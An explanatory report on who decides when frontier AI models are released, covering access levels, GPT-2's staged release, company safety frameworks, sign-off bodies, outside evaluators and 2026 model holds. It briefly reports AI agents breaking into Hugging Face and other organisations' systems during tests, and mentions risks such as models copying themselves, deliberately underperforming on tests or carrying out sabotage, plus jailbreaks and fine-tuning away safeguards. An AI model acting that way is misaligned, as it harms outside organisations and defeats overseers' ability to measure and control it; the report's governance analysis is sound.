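# Who decides when powerful AI systems are released, and how the public is prepared for them

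## What counts as releasing an AI system?

A release is any step that gives a new group of people access to an AI model. A model may have several releases. The company that trained it might first give access to its own engineers, then to a few vetted customers, then to anyone who signs up, and it might also publish the model's files for download. By default, the company decides the timing and safeguards for each release, although governments and regulators can now influence the decision in some places.

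A model is a program that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. What it has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Developers make a model into a usable system by adding an interface, filters and connections to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, uses two OpenAI products as examples. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access. The report also distinguishes "deployment", which means putting a finished system to use, from "release", which means making the model itself accessible to others. People often use the two words interchangeably. For the question of who decides, the choice of word matters less than who gains access and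 whether anyone can take that access back.

### Frontier models and agents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, translate it, debug a program and answer a chemistry question, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. A model that can find flaws in software can help engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a small number of companies make the first decision about each new level of capability. The frontier also moves as models improve, and a model that alarmed its developer in 2019 is far less capable than a free chatbot today.

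An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer, with little human direction. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the system plans, acts, checks the result and tries again. This autonomy makes release riskier because an agent can send a message, delete a file or log in to a server itself, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice. The people affected by an agent's actions have not agreed to any terms of service and may not know that an AI system is involved. An agent with an internet connection can affect strangers even while only the developer's employees have access to it. According to OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), persistence on long tasks gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and the company paused internal access to one such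 model after failures that its existing tests had not captured.

### The steps from a trained model to the public

The labels "open" and "closed" leave out most of the options a developer has for releasing a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access. At the first, fully closed, only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app. The fourth is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programmers build the model into their own software. The fifth is a downloadable model. At the sixth, full openness, the developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights.

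Releasing a model more openly helps outside researchers and auditors and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, since a developer can admit only approved people whether it hosts the model or lets them download it. Staged release fits the scheme awkwardly because it is more a schedule than a kind of access, so a staged model can end up almost anywhere on the gradient.

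Four forms of access matter most for who decides. The first is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any outside access. The company alone decides on this, and it can switch the model off at any moment, though that does not undo work the model has already done, including work on its successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the ones customers see. Companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them alter code or start training runs. Internal use generates none of the complaints, press coverage or independent research that outside use does, so regulators have to rely on what companies choose or are obliged to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research,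 argues that the most advanced future systems will all be used internally first. Internal deployment may therefore be the earliest stage at which a model can do harm, even though most people would not call it a release.

In a restricted release, the developer gives access to a group it selects, such as vetted companies or government agencies, on terms it writes. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can end access by closing an account. Handing over the model's files is much riskier, because the developer cannot see whether recipients pass them on. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI. In 2022 the company offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the model's weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

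General release, which gives access to anyone who signs up or pays, is what most people mean by a launch. The developer again decides by default, and if it hosts the model it keeps a good deal of control, since it can suspend users, limit how fast they send requests, add filters or withdraw the model. It cannot withdraw what the model has already produced, and other developers can use those outputs to reproduce some of the model's abilities without stealing its files. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

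Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) supplied the theory behind hosted access. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. "Use controls" govern who may use the model, for what, and which requests it will answer. "Modification and reproduction controls" keep users from removing those rules. The argument rests on the fact that software, including a file of model weights, is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who hosts a model lets people use it without giving them the weights.

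Shevlane doubts that developers can achieve the same control by publishing a model with pieces missing, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. Its replies were often offensive, so the researchers published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, and the others could not run it at all.

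Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Shevlane replies that other bodies could decide who gets access, or governments could regulate those decisions. That is true in principle, but until someone sets up such an arrangement, the developer controls access.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can then run or alter the model. The developer makes this decision only once, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how people who hold a copy can modify it, fine-tune it (train it further on data of their choosing), host it or pass it on, out of the developer's sight. Taking down the official download page does not remove those copies. Safeguards inside the model also protect less than they would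 on a hosted service, because users can train them away. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. It judged the technical remedies immature, though filtering dangerous material out of the training data showed some promise.

An open-weight release is permanent, and how much that matters depends on what the model can do. By early 2026, the research institute Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by six months to a year. In OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Large models need hardware that few individuals own, which slows their spread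 somewhat. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open weights drive innovation and proposes a tiered approach, in which developers publish weights when testing supports it and delay when it does not. The case for such a check is stronger for open weights than for any hosted release, because developers cannot withdraw published weights if they later find a problem.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

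The modern debate over release methods took shape after OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, it could write paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate abuse and spam. To give people time, the company published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

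OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists them as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the largest version to 5 November.

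Between stages, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. The standard terms required partners to report progress every four weeks and to give the company 30 days to review any paper for safety before submitting it. In August, OpenAI said its plan for the largest model could still change in response to a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version.

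Critics had objected within days of the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where researchers withhold news of a flaw until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could fix society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Above all, EFF doubted that one organisation could judge the social effects of its own work. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published both sides of the dispute. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for release, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company for considering misuse before publication.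 Others called the affair a publicity stunt.

EFF had a point about the missing date, because in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company adopted the term "staged release" in May, so the plan that later developers copied was partly improvised.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 1.5-billion version scored 6.91 and the 774-million version 6.72, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Solaiman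 and colleagues concluded that the field needed better methods for weighing benefits against harms before publication, shared arrangements for studying risk, and ways for laboratories to tell each other about upcoming releases. Such communication matters because a developer that delays alone gains time only until others publish similar models. While OpenAI waited, students at Brown University published one, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had meant to do the same but changed his mind.

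The finding on misuse deserves some caution. OpenAI had mostly watched public forums, and it said that well-resourced groups such as state agencies are hard to observe. One would also expect a quiet nine months whether OpenAI's caution had worked or had been unnecessary. OpenAI later leaned towards the second explanation in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes the treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on the release, objected in March 2025. He argued that the step-by-step release of GPT-2 had anticipated OpenAI's present policy of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems early and often so that society can adjust to each (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

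The meaning of "staged release" has changed somewhat since then. With GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of a larger model at each stage and could not recall them. Today the term usually means a planned release to successively wider groups, with a check between stages. Hosting models made this practical. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its newer models, including GPT-3, to approved developers through an API. It later reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI learned this by seeing how people used the hosted models, which it could not do with downloaded copies of GPT-2.

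### Who can affect a release

In all these cases the developer chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly because testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that developers still largely determined how their systems were released. Many developers now commit to a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who signs off. Other parties can also influence releases, but what each can do in practice depends on the country and the contract.

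| Party | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets the date, audience and safeguards; can hold the model back | Can restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |
| Investors and cloud partners | Can press for launch or delay; can attach conditions to money and computing power | Can refuse further funds or stop hosting the model |
| Testers | Can report dangerous capabilities and advise against release | Can keep testing, and publish if their contracts allow |
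| Regulators | Can demand information or tests where a law empowers them | Can investigate, fine or order changes within their legal powers |
| Executive government | Can negotiate with the developer or use existing powers to restrict access | Can limit official use or seek a withdrawal |
| Legislators | Can require tests, reports or prior approval | Can hold inquiries and change the law |
| Courts | Can block a release, or a government order against one, if someone sues | Can award damages and settle what the law means |
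| The public | Can comment, campaign and vote | Can refuse to use the system, report harm or sue |

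## How do developers decide whether a model is ready?

The companies that build frontier models decide whether to release them by following safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but the companies still choose most of the thresholds.

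The frameworks change often, so the date of a version matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. The company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

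### From threshold to system card

The procedure starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the lower of OpenAI's two levels, "High", needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the higher level, "Critical", also needs them during development. OpenAI assigned the "Critical" level to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI keeps a separate list of risks it cannot yet measure well, such as a model copying itself to other computers or deliberately underperforming in tests.

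Anthropic's July 2026 policy has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Keep its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters, access controls and security measures |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
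| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and submit its risk reports to outside review |

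ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of protections. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. In February 2026, Anthropic set its novel-weapons threshold at significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The version in force since May requires more skill, because the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but less harm, because the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) explained in its version history that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the threshold while its own models were approaching it.

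Next, the developer tests the model against the thresholds. Evaluators have to get the model's best performance, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low.

Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff now argue the case from all the evidence, which leaves more to judgement. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage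 by the model.

The developer then matches safeguards to the results. Anthropic's 2024 plan for its ASL-3 protections had four layers:

- access controls, under which vetted customers can get looser restrictions for beneficial work;
- classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring that looks for misuse after the event;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

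Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the other safeguards.

After that, the company writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic used to list the controls that each safety level required. It now asks its staff for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely and publishes this reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the test evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. Staff can adapt an argument to a new kind of model more easily than a checklist, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has met the standard. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

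Each model comes out with a system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model, but if a new model is significantly more capable than anything it has publicly analysed before, the company must also publish an analysis of that model's risks at release.

### Who signs off

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the test results and safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for stronger protection or advise delay, according to AiNews. Management then decides, and the board can reverse its decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

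At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the decision. They approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans for deployment or further development. They then send their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

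The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only when Anthropic's reason for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A company in a race will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require more approvals for it. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects.

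The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed two internal councils, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, among the bodies that could approve a response when a model came close to a threshold.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management | The board, advised by its Safety and Security Committee | Committee members are directors, not executives |
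| Anthropic | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust can withhold approval when the case rests on marginal risk | Trustees have no financial stake |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety teams | Internal councils | Google's senior management | None of the councils |

At all three companies, the people who make the first decision work for the company. The directors on OpenAI's committee are independent of management, but they owe duties to OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees come closest to outsiders, but they usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it, and their main power is over who sits on the board.

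Anthropic's employees provide another check. The company promises to show at least 200 of them the unredacted Risk Report and to investigate anonymous complaints that it has broken its policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These promises matter because staff may be the only people outside the leadership who know what a redacted passage contains.

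Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought in public shareholders, who may lose money when the company delays a model. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted this tension in September, after the company confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The listing does not by itself change who must sign off. Under the July policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The trust has no veto, so the safeguard against commercial pressure depends mostly on who the directors are.

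### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, the company reported that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

Under Anthropic's policy, a model that reaches CB-1 can still be released if certain conditions are met. Anthropic had already met those conditions for earlier models. Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was the first to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME at the time that the company's modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. By the time of Opus 5.5, the filters and access controls were standard, and the policy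 required Anthropic to keep them at least as strong as before.

The CB-2 finding had more influence on the terms of release. If Anthropic had judged that the model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, it would have had to extend its protections to more scientific uses, which would probably have blocked some legitimate work. The policy also recommends that any developer past this threshold be able to withstand well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own. Few people outside the company can check such a judgement, because the details of the tests could help someone build a weapon.

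The policy sets no threshold that a model must meet on misalignment. Anthropic commits to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains. It also recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. A "low" rating therefore means Anthropic accepted some remaining risk. The CB-1 protections were in place, the model had not reached CB-2, and misalignment risk was rated low, so nothing in the policy called for delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to decide.

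### When a rival moves first

A framework puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its competitors do not follow one. In April 2025, OpenAI addressed this by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

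That second condition is weaker than it looks, because the norm can fall. If several companies each promise to stay a little above the average, they can all lower their standards together and keep their promises. The clause has a reasonable motive, though. Once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, strict limits on one company's model prevent less harm but still get in the way of honest users.

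Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version, in 2023, had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, GovAI notes. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

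Anthropic described the problem as one of collective action, because the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful developers paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

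What remains is a set of commitments that depend on competitors. The promise to copy a competitor's safeguard covers any model, but the promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" ones, meaning those past the automated-research threshold:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
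| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover a close race against careless rivals, and Anthropic promises no delay in that case, even though it worries people most and the company used it to justify the rewrite. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which gives outsiders nothing to hold it to. By July, Anthropic had also said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover.

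Critics regarded the change as a broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, argued that the old policy was plainly presented as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written "we will do this if others do" if it had meant that. The post, which gave personal views and not the company's, said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also granted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

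Both sides describe the old policy accurately, since it stated a firm rule and also said the rule could change. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome offers little protection when it is needed, and this was foreseeable. Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise, made in 2023, to define the ASL-4 level by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and later added that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 policy had also promised detailed warning-sign tests, which were missing.

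### What outside testers see

Pre-release testing by outsiders began informally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grew out of a group at the research organisation ARC that examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. The group acknowledged that judging the launched model reliably would require experiments on its final version, including further training by the testers. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

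Access has improved since then. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with this material can test the company's reasoning as well as the model's behaviour, though the company still chooses which documents to hand over.

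Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, are meant to narrow that gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to them on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted them to check whether safety practices were being followed, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

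Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but as late as 5 October both companies were negotiating for strict control over publication, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that staff who moved between laboratories would carry trade secrets with them. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

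Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic may share architecture details in some cases after internal approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

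Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, provided it does not reveal the content (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's terms). This protection is useful because a reader who learns that METR objected to a cut at least knows that something relevant is missing.

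Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Outsiders find it hardest to check the company on this subject, yet SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review.

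Under its policy's formal review process, Anthropic sends a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic must follow this process if the report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would stop an outside researcher from judging the risk. It must also arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the trust requests one. Risk Reports cover models already on sale, so the reviewers may be assessing a release decision made months earlier. Embedded staff can examine a model during training, when a finding might still change that decision.

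None of these outsiders can stop a release. METR can warn Anthropic's staff and publish its findings, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, while AI companies choose which evaluators to invite.

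Money also complicates evaluators' independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, though in its early years it accepted free computing credits from them. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk offending a developer. By contrast, Faculty, which Anthropic has named as an evaluator, is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. Critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compared the conflicts of interest in private AI auditing to those in accountancy.

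OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when Anthropic announced the METR team. An earlier case suggests why the terms of such arrangements will matter. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, while outside researchers were preparing the final report on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies they assess.

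### Who checks that a company follows its own framework

Companies have done most of the checking themselves. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and one set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It also relaxed some of the rules it had not met, extending the interval between tests from three months to six on the grounds that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is plausible, but a company that judges its own compliance and can change the rules will tend to judge itself favorably.

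The current policy adds an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe. A company could pass every review and still release a model it should have held back, as long as it got the required sign-offs on time.

To meet their legal duties, companies now also write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal decisions. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this shows a company will produce one submission for the law and another "for real". He values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish,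 which often contain embarrassing findings, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that xAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic or OpenAI would find difficult to game if they chose to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. In his reply, Mowshowitz supports those requirements but points out that the major developers already test their models and invite outsiders to do so. In his view, consequences for bad test results are missing.

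## When have companies held a model back, and why?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each delayed a frontier model or limited who could use it. They made these decisions themselves, usually citing safety or security. Some decisions kept a finished model from the public, giving outsiders time to prepare for it. Others stopped training, which gave the company time to prepare. Nobody outside the company would have noticed that training had stopped if the company hadn't disclosed it.

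An earlier, shorter delay came in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week, staff concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision "painful".

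Most of the 2026 holds lasted longer, and several came after models caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

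### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first had models in what it calls the Mythos class in February 2026. In April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access only to a small group of cyber defence partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

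Anthropic chose the partners. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) recounts that on 2 June the company announced it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. These are sensible choices, because a successful attack on a water company or a hospital harms people who have never used an AI system. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the head start most helped organisations with enough engineers to do all of that within a few months.

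Everyone else had to wait for the partners to fix the software they shared. A hospital outside the programme benefited when a partner fixed an operating system they both used, but it could not use Mythos to check its own programs. Independent security researchers and volunteers who maintain small software projects were in the same position unless Anthropic admitted them to the programme.

An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on the company's safety announcements. This was less serious than a theft of weights, but it meant that Anthropic had failed to restrict access to a model it had just called too dangerous for the public.

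The hold ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger cyber safeguards, to the public. The White House shut that release down within about a week (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). Anthropic still sells its strongest models in two forms. When it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, only vetted organisations could use Mythos.

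In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's view that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". She also reports Anthropic's statement in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so Glasswing's first partners had roughly six months before attackers could run a similar model without supervision. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but one came close in about four, at least in the skill that had worried Anthropic most. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June therefore had less time than Anthropic had probably planned for.

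### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI held back work on GPT-6 Astra before launching it. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On 18 August it announced a wider pause. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always intended to act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its work on safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue.

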